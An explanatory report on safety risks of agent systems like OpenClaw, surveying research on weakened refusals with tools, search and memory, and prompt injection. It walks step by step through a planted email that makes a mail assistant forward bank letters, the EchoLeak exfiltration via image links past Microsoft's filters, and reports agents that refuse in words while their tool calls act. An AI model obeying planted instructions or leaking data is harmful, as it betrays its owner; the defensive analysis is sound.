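# Safety risks of joining language models, personas, memory, tools and internet access in one agent system

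## The parts of a combined agent system and how they are joined

A combined agent system is a language model together with the things that let it act: a persona, a memory that outlasts the conversation, web search and other tools, and a hosting service through which people and programs reach it. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can write a fraudulent email but cannot send it, and it keeps nothing once the conversation ends. The same model connected to a mailbox and a timer can send email while its owner sleeps.

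The code that connects the parts is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompt, processes the model's answer, calls outside tools, keeps track of state and repeats the cycle without anyone directing each step. The model only produces text, and the harness acts on some of it. All of the agent's powers, such as access to the mail password and permission to delete files, are therefore in the harness.

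Among real systems, these parts are easiest to see in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent first released in November 2025. It runs on its owner's machine with full system access, and the owner talks to it through messaging apps. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, put the number of deployed instances at over 220,000. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counted more than 16,000 code contributions in the version released on 30 August 2026. Because the software changes this fast, the file names and defaults below may change even where the design stays the same.

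### The parts

On each call, the language model reads one body of text, called the context window, and continues it. It retains nothing between calls. OpenClaw can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, and an owner can swap one for another without changing the rest of the system.

A persona is the agent's character, values and manner. Part of it comes from the model's training, and the rest is text in a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation) or in a file. OpenClaw keeps the persona in a file called SOUL.md, whose stated contents are "persona, boundaries, tone". Other files hold the agent's name (IDENTITY.md), a profile of the owner (USER.md) and operating instructions (AGENTS.md). *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw into seven components, including the gateway, the memory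 system and the skill system, and the persona is not one of them. That seems right as engineering, because no separate mechanism keeps the agent in character. The model reads a page of text describing the persona along with the rest of its input.

Tools are functions in the harness that the model can request by name, such as searching the web, reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Skills extend this set. Each skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The model reads the instructions, but Wang, Tu and colleagues point out that code in a skill can run directly on the host machine without the model inspecting it. Persona and memory files, by contrast, affect the system only when the model reads them.

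OpenClaw stores its memory mainly in text files. MEMORY.md is a curated summary of lasting facts and preferences, and dated files hold daily notes that the model can search. These files, along with the persona and skill files, carry over from one session to the next and make up the agent's persistent state.

OpenClaw is hosted by a gateway, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes as a process that stays running on the owner's machine. The gateway holds the connections to Telegram, WhatsApp and other channels, authenticates callers and routes each message to the right conversation. It also runs OpenClaw's scheduler, cron, which is separate from the model. Cron stores jobs, wakes the agent at the set time and can deliver the result to a chat channel. A second timer, the heartbeat, started a turn every 30 minutes by default in January 2026,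 according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). The standard heartbeat text is an instruction to read a checklist file, consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check in with the user during the day. The harness passes this text to the model word for word as a user message, just as it would a request from a person.

### A mail assistant

Suppose an owner sets up an email assistant that can search the web, read the owner's mailbox and send from the owner's address. It reports over a private chat channel, and a scheduled task has it summarise new mail every hour. Rudolph describes a very similar set-up as a typical first use of OpenClaw, in which the agent watches an inbox for messages from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due.

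| Part | What it holds or does | Who can write the text that comes in through it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona file | Character, tone, things never to do | The owner, and the assistant if it can edit the file |
| Memory file | Facts and preferences from earlier sessions | The assistant and the owner |
| Web search | Returns pages and extracts | Anyone with a website |
| Mailbox | Receives mail, sends as the owner | Anyone who knows the address |
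| Chat channel | Carries requests and replies | The owner |
| Hourly task | Repeats one fixed request | The owner, who wrote it once |

Every item on this list is ordinary, and the owner chose each one for a good reason. But two of the six let strangers add text to the model's input, and one of those two can also send text out.

### One turn, step by step

A turn is everything that happens between an incoming message and the agent's final reply. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the order as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. Turns within a session run one at a time, so two messages that arrive together do not start competing turns.

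At the top of the hour the scheduler fires, and the gateway finds the session to which the task belongs. The harness then writes a fresh system prompt, as it does for every run. The layout in OpenClaw's *System prompt*, together with the usual position of the conversation, gives roughly this sequence from top to bottom:

1. Guidance on using tools and on carrying a task through to the end, followed by a short safety reminder against seeking power or bypassing oversight.
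2. A list of available skills, with the name, description and file location of each.
3. The working directory and pointers to the documentation.
4. The workspace files, including persona and memory.
5. Sections that vary from turn to turn, such as the rules for the current chat channel and details of the machine.
6. The conversation so far, ending with the new message, here the request to summarise new mail.

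Within the fourth item, the files appear in the order AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, TOOLS.md (the owner's notes on tools) and MEMORY.md, according to *Workspace Structure*, a third-party reading of the source code. By default, the harness cuts off each file after 20,000 characters and the whole set after 60,000. It includes only the list of skills, and the model opens a skill's instructions when it judges that a task needs them.

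Sources differ slightly on the fourth item. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the research group Bau Lab, the model opens SOUL.md and MEMORY.md itself as its first action, because AGENTS.md contains an instruction to do so. According to OpenClaw's own manual, the harness pastes the files into the prompt, except that when OpenAI's Codex software runs the model, the prompt usually contains only a note pointing to the memory search tool instead of the memory file. A model that has to open a file itself could fail to read it, but once the text is loaded, it is in the context window either way.

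The harness now calls the model, which returns either a reply in words or a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For the mail assistant, the first output is a request to list unread messages. The harness logs in to the mail server, fetches the messages, appends them to the context window and calls the model again. One message mentions a school trip to a museum, so the model requests a web search for the opening hours. The harness runs the search and appends the results. On the third call the model returns a summary and no tool request, which ends the loop. The gateway delivers the summary to the owner's chat.

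By that third call, the context window holds the owner's persona file, the assistant's memories, emails from several strangers and the text of a museum website, one after another.

The configuration determines whether an agent's tool requests are checked or restricted. OpenClaw offers approval prompts, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (which limit the files, programs and networks an agent can reach). But for a single trusted operator, the default is to run commands on the host machine without asking. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as an intentional choice about user experience. An assistant that needs approval for every command is much less useful, especially when the operator is asleep.

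### What the turn leaves behind

The harness routinely saves the conversation, but the agent's changes to its own files are more consequential. While it works, the model can request a change to MEMORY.md or to the day's notes, for instance to record that the owner wants school mail at the top of every summary. When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Just before that, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important to memory. OpenClaw also runs a background pass called dreaming, which distils useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md.

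The agent loads the results at the start of its next turn. Wang, Tu and colleagues call this a self-modification loop and say it makes such agents both useful and vulnerable. An assistant that learns its owner's habits has to be able to rewrite the text that guides its behavior, so anyone who can influence what it writes also has some influence over what it does later.

The loop has limits. OpenClaw gives sub-agents, the helper sessions that a main agent starts for larger jobs, only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, so they work without the persona or the long-term memory. Daily notes enter ordinary turns only when the model searches for them, though the harness may prepend recent ones to the first turn after a reset.

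### Why instructions and data run together

The mail assistant's owner could easily sort the text in its context window into instructions (the persona file and the hourly request) and material to work on (the emails and the museum page). The model does not receive the text sorted this way. Before each call, the software turns the whole context into a single sequence of tokens, which are word fragments each represented by a number, and the model computes a probability for the next token given all the earlier ones, p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). Nothing in that expression records who wrote each token or whether its author had any right to give orders.

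Developers mark the regions of the context window with special tokens that show, for example, where the system prompt ends or a tool result begins. They also train models to give the operator's text more weight than a web page's. This helps, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency that usually holds but can fail. Wang, Ba and colleagues cite work in which forged role markers placed in outside content blurred the distinction between a user's instructions and a tool's output. A context window lacks the separation that a database offers, where a programmer can send the command and a customer's input in different slots and the database will never execute the input.

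Training the model to ignore every instruction in an email would be a poor solution, because owners often want those instructions followed. An owner might reasonably say "Send the school whatever they're asking for", which requires the assistant to read and act on a stranger's message. Skill files raise the same difficulty, since they are documents from elsewhere written to direct the agent. Which sentences count as instructions depends on what the owner meant, and a sentence's position in the text is only a rough guide to that.

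OpenClaw's developers describe the safety text in their system prompt as advisory and point operators to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and channel allowlists for enforcement. In their trust model, they advise designers to assume that the language model can be manipulated and to limit the damage when it is. They also close vulnerability reports that show only prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This rule is consistent with the rest of their approach, since they don't promise that the model will resist manipulation, but owners may still find it unsettling.

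Untrusted content is any text or image that someone other than the user or operator could have created or altered. For the mail assistant, this includes all incoming mail and every search result, even the harmless ones, because the term depends only on who could have produced the content. Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the agent, for example by messaging it in a group chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, document or email.

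Direct and indirect injection call for different precautions. An owner can prevent most direct injection by controlling who may message the agent. This matters a good deal in OpenClaw, where everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. A list of approved contacts on the chat channel doesn't prevent indirect injection, because the mail assistant's job is to read what strangers send.

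Exfiltration means sending private data out of the system to someone who should not have it. It can happen without a break-in. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, warn that data can leave through seemingly legitimate channels. The mail assistant could send private data in an email or, less obviously, in a web search, which transmits whatever words the model puts in the query.

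Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have influenced it. A plain text file keeps no such record, so a line in MEMORY.md looks the same whether the owner dictated it or the assistant copied it from a newsletter. OpenClaw now stores some of this information separately from the text. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, each indexed piece of memory carries one of four origin labels (owner, agent, untrusted or system), and text cannot change its label by claiming to come from the owner. Once a tool brings in something from the network, everything the assistant writes in the rest of that turn counts as untrusted in memory, and the dreaming pass leaves out untrusted material. The developers acknowledge that a gap remains, because a tool with access to the files can still write to them directly.

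## How a model's refusals change when search, tools and user history are added

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but most of that training and testing takes place in plain chat, as Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text*. In the mail assistant, a request arrives along with a persona, tool descriptions, memories and search results. A model that refuses a request when it is sent alone may not refuse it there, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

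In the experiments below, the harmful requests come from the user, not from indirect prompt injection. Researchers compare the same model with and without the added component. Most report an attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils or attempts. The term also covers plain requests that use no trick in the wording.

### Browser agents

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduces BrowserART, a test suite of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, each paired with a chat version. For instance, one chat version asks for a deceptive email, and the browser version asks the agent to write it in a webmail page. The researchers tested eight leading models of 2024, mostly on imitation websites so that no real person would receive anything.

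GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusal training). The gap varied a lot between models and was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, which attempted 11% and 10% of the requests as agents. These figures count attempts, whether or not they would have caused harm.

In some logs, the agent wrote that it couldn't help and then clicked the button anyway. In others, it refused several times in a row before acting. A chat usually ends with the refusal, but a harness that keeps calling the model gives it another chance to comply. If a model refused 90% of the time at each step, independently, it would refuse at all ten of ten steps only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Real steps aren't independent, so this arithmetic shows only the direction of the effect.

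*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies three design features that weaken refusals: such multi-step action, placing the user's request inside the system prompt, and feeding the model a running record of what it has seen and done. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the web agent in that study failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the standalone model refused. Chiang, Lee and colleagues also warn that tests on mock-up websites can mislead, which applies to most of BrowserART.

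### Newer models and closer matches

Comparing a model's refusals in chat with its refusals as an agent can mislead. A chat model asked to transfer money may answer that it has no way to do so, which looks like a refusal but doesn't show whether the model would be willing to. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts only responses that decline because the request is harmful or disallowed. Gupta and colleagues reduce the problem differently, by leaving all mention of tools out of their chat prompts.

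Five open models each received 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Every request came in a chat version and a version with tools. Code checked each tool call against 20 rules, for example whether the model had left a required approval field empty. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

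Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety reminders cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested more recent commercial models in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They put four GPT models into five harnesses built for scientific research and submitted 50 requests to make chemical compounds more harmful. They submitted some requests as written. They reworded others into the past tense or used an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewording the request based on the model's earlier answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful answer in three scored attempts, first for the model alone and then as a range across the five agents.

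| Model | Direct request: bare / agents | Past tense: bare / agents | Adaptive attack: bare / agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 / 2–72 | 16 / 2–58 | 56 / 36–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 / 4–50 | 26 / 16–50 | 2 / 38–60 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10 / 8–28 | 36 / 20–40 | 10 / 28–66 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4 / 2–4 | 16 / 8–22 | 2 / 8–30 |

For direct requests, GPT-6-Luna no longer shows a gap between the bare model and the model inside a harness. With GPT-5.2, one harness, DrugAgent, raised harmful answers from 2% to 72%. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-6-Luna still shows a gap, but it is probably smaller than the table suggests. The adaptive attack did worse than switching to the past tense against three of the four bare models, so its search may have been poor (Lee and colleagues ran it once per system). With the wording that worked best on each system, GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers to 16% of requests on its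 own and 18–30% inside a harness. The difference is still large for GPT-5.5, at 26% and 52–60%.

Alone, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46% of direct requests, and with DrugAgent it refused 9%, yet harmful answers were rare in both cases. Many responses must therefore have neither refused nor given effective help. Some may have been safe partial answers, and others may have got the chemistry wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors won't protect anyone for long as models improve. However, three of the five harnesses made GPT-6-Luna refuse more often than it did alone.

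The gap seems to have narrowed, at least for plain requests to one recent model, but it would be rash to assume the same of agents in general. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 176 harmful tasks on agents using GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, and the agents refused about 40% of them.

### Search

Retrieval, or fetching documents and adding them to the context window, is a milder addition than a browser that can post and send, because the agent still only answers questions. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (earlier titled *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia search and with open web search. Four were small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini.

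Yu and colleagues measured how often five models refused two sets of harmful prompts. On one set, the average refusal rate was 97% without retrieval, 80% with Wikipedia, and 78% or 83% with the open web, depending on which of two agent frameworks they used. On the other set, it fell from 84% without retrieval to 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with the web. Nearly all of the drop in these averages comes with Wikipedia, and the open web adds little, although Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access broadens. Answers to biased questions also became more stereotyped with retrieval.

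The study also compared the agents with "uncensored" versions of the open models, whose internal refusal mechanism had been removed. On one set of bias questions, Llama 3.2 with web search refused less often than its uncensored version did without search (about 46% versus 74%). On harmful requests, however, the uncensored models usually refused least.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues varied the retrieval while keeping Llama 3.2 as the model. A single retrieved document produced most of the decline. Allowing ten documents per search and four rounds of searching increased the decline only slightly, and tripling the accuracy of the search did not increase it. Safety scores on harmless prompts did not change significantly. Telling the model to consider ethical concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards restored some of the lost refusals in most cases.

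Yu and colleagues hypothesise that retrieved content may shift the model from judging a request to summarising information about it, or that the agent's instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety instructions. The one-document test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the agent received the document and the instructions together. Running the agent with its usual instructions and an empty search result would help separate them.

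### Stored personal history

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that ordinary facts about the user, stored in memory, also weaken refusals. They loaded the chat histories of ten fictional users, full of hobbies, work and travel plans, into five memory systems. They then gave five models 750 harmful queries, each with three retrieved memories. The baseline was the same model with the same prompt template but no information about the user.

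Every combination of model and memory system gave more harmful answers on average than the same model without memory. The rate for GPT-4o rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system, and the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 9% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate without memory, 23.1%, and rose by 3.7 to 6.5 points. Some types of query showed much larger increases than these averages. On queries about self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers 1% of the time without memory and 20–40% of the time with it.

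Guo and colleagues call the effect intent legitimation. In one of their examples, the agent's memory records that the user goes hiking, so the agent interprets a dangerous question as one about campfires and answers in detail. The memory is accurate, and nobody put it there to cause harm. A personal assistant should use memory to interpret what the user means, but here the model infers a harmless meaning too readily.

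They tested this by adding conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, illness or loneliness, to some users' histories. GPT-4o's harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the query's topic, and stayed level or fell on other topics. This is good evidence that the content of the memories matters, because extra text alone should have affected all topics about equally. Memories also moved Qwen3-8B's internal representation of harmful queries towards that of harmless ones.

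A further test by Guo and colleagues is less convincing. They had the agent pick out memories that might excuse a request and add a reminder not to use them that way. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful answers by between 19% and 32%, which they take as a sign that intent legitimation is the main cause. But with two of the three memory systems, the rate fell below that of the model with no memory, so the reminder must also have worked as a general safety warning. It also made one memory system noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions about the user.

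The agents in this study could only talk, so Guo and colleagues don't show what happens when an agent has both memories and tools, as the mail assistant does.

### Which explanation fits

Context length is the easiest explanation for weaker refusals to test, but it fits the results poorly. Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, and only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. Yu and colleagues weakened refusals with only one document, and Guo and colleagues did so with only three memories. A static page isn't quite the same as a long record of an agent's own actions, so length may still contribute in longer tasks.

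Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training contains too few examples of agents at work. This explanation fits most of the results, including the improvement in GPT-6-Luna if OpenAI trained it on such cases. But it would fit almost any result, because one can describe nearly any failure as something missing from the training data.

Harnesses usually describe tools to the model in a structured format called a schema. Pan and colleagues argue that this format cues the model to carry out the task. With Llama 3.1 8B, moving the same requests from chat to an agent prompt lowered the refusal rate from 58% to 3%. They then measured how well an internal signal associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

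The signal scored 0.927 in chat. Adding a role description left it about the same, instructions on tool use lowered it to 0.891, and the tool descriptions lowered it to 0.740. Ordinary chat text of the same length scored 0.916. The score recovered to 0.885 when Pan and colleagues rewrote the tool descriptions as plain text, but stayed low, at 0.776, when they kept the schema and replaced its words with nonsense. Two other small models showed a similar pattern.

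This conflicts with two other results. Kumar and colleagues gave their models dummy tools without a browser and found them about as robust as in chat. When Lee and colleagues switched off the tools in Biomni, one of their harnesses, the adaptive attack's success rate rose from 56% to 60% with GPT-5.5 and fell from 28% to 22% with GPT-6-Luna, with both still far above the 2% for the bare models.

The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that large commercial models have had refusal training with tools present, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, and small open models have had less. A comparison by Pan and colleagues supports this. They had each model judge whether a request was safe before acting, with the tools described either in a schema or in plain text. Switching from the schema to plain text raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful tasks from 6% to 72% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's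 from 66% to 57%.

Another possible explanation is that added text weakens refusals by supporting the request. The best evidence for this is the matching themes in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but they concern memories. The evidence for retrieved documents is weaker. If documents weakened refusals this way, better search should have weakened them further, but Yu and colleagues saw no such effect. Their measure of search accuracy came from a separate fact-checking dataset, so this is only mild evidence against the explanation. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a related effect on people, who may trust an answer because it cites documents that don't support it.

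These failures probably have no single cause. Even the weakened refusal signal explains only some of them. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level during tool use, they prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model. The models then mostly made no call rather than a safer one.

### What a test of the bare model can show

A chat test shows whether a model recognises and declines a harmful request under the conditions of the test. It is also the only way to tell whether a weakness was already in the model or was introduced by the harness. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the test for that reason, and their results include both kinds of weakness. Without any harness, the adaptive attack already succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-5.2, and one harness reduced this to 36%.

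A model's refusal in chat is a poor guide to what it will do with the same request as an agent. In Gupta and colleagues' data, Qwen3-14B made an unsafe tool call on 54% of all harmful requests and on 52% of those it had refused in chat, so knowing about the refusal hardly helps predict the unsafe call. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures are 29% and 23%, which makes the refusal a little more useful as a predictor, but not enough to rely on.

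Testing the complete agent doesn't help much if the tester reads only its text replies. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found 219 cases across six models in which the model refused in text while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action. These cases occurred even with safety instructions in the system prompt. In about three quarters of them, the model made just one forbidden call.

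Lee and colleagues advise repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic connecting them changes. This is practical for a company that releases a fixed product, but much harder for a personal agent like OpenClaw, whose model, skills and memory can change at any time. The effect of memory also depends on the user's circumstances. In a harder version of Guo and colleagues' test, with queries written to suit each fictional user, memory did the most damage for a user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for comfort, and the least for one who mostly chatted about daily routines.

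## How outside text becomes action, and which combinations of access are dangerous

The harmful requests in the experiments above came from users. In indirect prompt injection, they come from a stranger. The stranger needs only a way to get text into the agent's context window, and does not need a password or any contact with the owner.

### One attack on the mail assistant

Suppose an attacker knows the owner's email address and wants the owner's letters from the bank.

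1. The attacker writes what looks like a delivery notice. One passage is meant for any assistant that reads it, and requests that the assistant find recent letters from the bank and forward them to an outside address.
2. At 3 a.m. the hourly task starts a turn. The model requests the unread mail, and the harness adds it to the context window, next to the persona, the memories and the owner's standing request.
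3. On the next call, the model returns a request to search the mailbox for the bank's letters. At this point the injection has worked.
4. The harness runs the search with the owner's password and adds the letters to the context window.
5. The model requests an outgoing email that contains the letters, addressed to the attacker, and the harness sends it.
6. The model writes its usual summary, which the owner reads at breakfast. It may well mention a delivery notice.

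The harness turned text into action at steps 4 and 5. It had a well-formed request and a valid password, and it required no approval. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection in an agent with tools as an authorization problem, not a content problem. The owner had authorised the assistant to read old mail and send new mail, but not for the author of a delivery notice. The harness has no record of whose wishes a request serves.

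| Part | What it contributed | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to new mail | Let the attacker's text in | This attack fails, though a web page could carry the same text |
| The model's response | Turned the text into tool requests | The attack fails this time, but another wording may work |
| Access to old mail | Supplied the bank's letters | The attacker gets no letters but can still send mail in the owner's name |
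| Permission to send mail | Carried the letters out | The letters stay put, unless something else, such as a search query, can carry them |
| No approval step | Let both requests run unseen | The owner has a chance to notice the strange address |
| The hourly task | Started the turn at night | The theft happens later, when the owner next asks about mail |

The persona and memory files were not involved here. The owner could make step 3 less likely by adding a line to the persona file that forbids forwarding bank letters, but the model's action would still depend on which piece of text influenced it more.

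Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, uses a very similar example and points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If it works on 1% of the assistants that read it, the attacker gets ten people's letters.

### The lethal trifecta

The theft depended on access to new mail, access to old mail and permission to send. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, describes the general pattern in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could carry the data out.

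Willison starts from the premise that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data. An owner can tell the model to ignore instructions in emails, but a model doesn't behave the same way every time, and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. He therefore advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid the combination altogether.

That advice is hard to follow because the three properties are so easy to combine. A mailbox has all three by itself. So did the official connector between AI agents and GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It could read private code, read public issue reports, which anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. The connector used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for attaching tools to models, and Willison complains that the protocol encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Each tool may be reasonable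 on its own, but its developer can't know what else the owner has connected.

Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the channel that sent data out rather than by making the model ignore the planted text. People who connect their own tools have no vendor to make such fixes for them.

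The number of attack paths also grows faster than the number of connections. Each path needs one untrusted source, one private store and one outward channel, so the total is the product of the three counts. Suppose the mail assistant reads incoming mail, web pages and documents that other people share. It can open the mail archive, the memory file, the calendar and a folder of tax records. Data can leave by email, in search queries or in comments on shared documents. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 paths. If the owner adds the assistant to a group chat, which is both a fourth source and a fourth outward channel, the total rises by 28 to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

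The count includes every possible path but doesn't measure how likely any of them is to work. It is most useful for deciding what to remove. Of the original 36 paths, removing the tax folder closes 9, removing outgoing email closes 12, and removing every outward channel closes all 36.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had all three properties even though it could not send email. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that one email to an employee could make Copilot leak confidential data from the employee's files, an attack they called EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from outside the organisation leads the model to use data from inside it.

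*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the sequence. The attacker only has to send the email. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. Copilot follows the planted instructions and writes an answer that includes an image whose web address contains confidential details. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and that request sends the details to the attacker. The attack is called zero-click because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot.

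Microsoft had three defences in place. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but it missed the researchers' instructions, which were worded as a normal business request to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The last two gaps were ordinary programming oversights that a programmer can fix permanently. The classifier's mistake is harder to prevent because the classifier had to infer the purpose of a text.

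Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal actual data from a production system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That seems overstated. EchoLeak was new mainly because it didn't require the user to click anything, and Willison, writing on the day Aim Labs published, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

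The data left through the display of Copilot's answer rather than through a tool, so an administrator who checked Copilot's permissions would have found nothing that sends messages. Images, link previews and links that a user might click therefore belong on any list of an agent's outward channels.

### How often models follow planted instructions

These combinations would matter much less if models never followed instructions planted in outside text. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and the best models now usually do. How well this protects an owner depends on who is attacking and how many times they try.

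Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injection attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for competing models went as high as 92%. Narisetty and colleagues give the same three figures for Opus 4.5 but say that they come from coding tasks.

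Repeated attack attempts are evidently not independent. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ, or about 38% for ten attempts and about 99% for a hundred. The measured figure is close to this for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred. Some situations are easy to attack and others are very hard, and repeating an attack in a hard one achieves little.

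A simple model that could explain this assumes that attacks have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of situations and never succeed in the rest. The expected success rates are then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Two adjustable numbers fitted to three measurements don't prove much, and in reality difficulty probably varies gradually. But the model shows why the average can mislead. After a hundred attack emails, an owner whose assistant is in the vulnerable group has almost certainly lost data, while an owner in the other group has lost none. Their risk per attempt is either 7.5% or zero, rather than 4.7%, and they can't learn from the benchmark which group they are in.

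Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 includes several more recent tests. One uses 1,804 fixed attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions, in 37 scenarios. The others use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from experience and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives success rates for models with extended thinking on. "Probes" are detectors Anthropic added to catch planted instructions.

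| Model | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Older Shade, per attempt | Newer Shade, per attempt | Newer Shade with probes, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Models from other companies did worse against the fixed attacks. Attacks on the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and for most of these models the rate was between 24% and 53%. Tool use is probably the most relevant part of that test for a mail assistant, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded there. Most of the successful attacks came when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

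The adaptive results are much worse, and the order of the models changes. Opus 5 held up better than Fable 5.1 against the older version of Shade but worse against the newer one, so a single figure can't rank them. The results from the older version also confirm that successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios. At a success rate of 9.3% per attempt, 200 independent attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine withstood every attempt.

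Anthropic considers the newer Shade a stress test more than a realistic opponent, because it practises on the same scenarios in which it is tested. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That argument is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for OpenClaw, because anyone can install a copy and practise on it for as long as they like.

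The Fable 5.1 figures also show a failure caused by joining parts. When a separate filter flags a request as possible hacking, it sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the newer Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came from that group, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter meant to prevent one kind of harm had sent requests to a model that was easier to manipulate. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks too, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones before they reached it.

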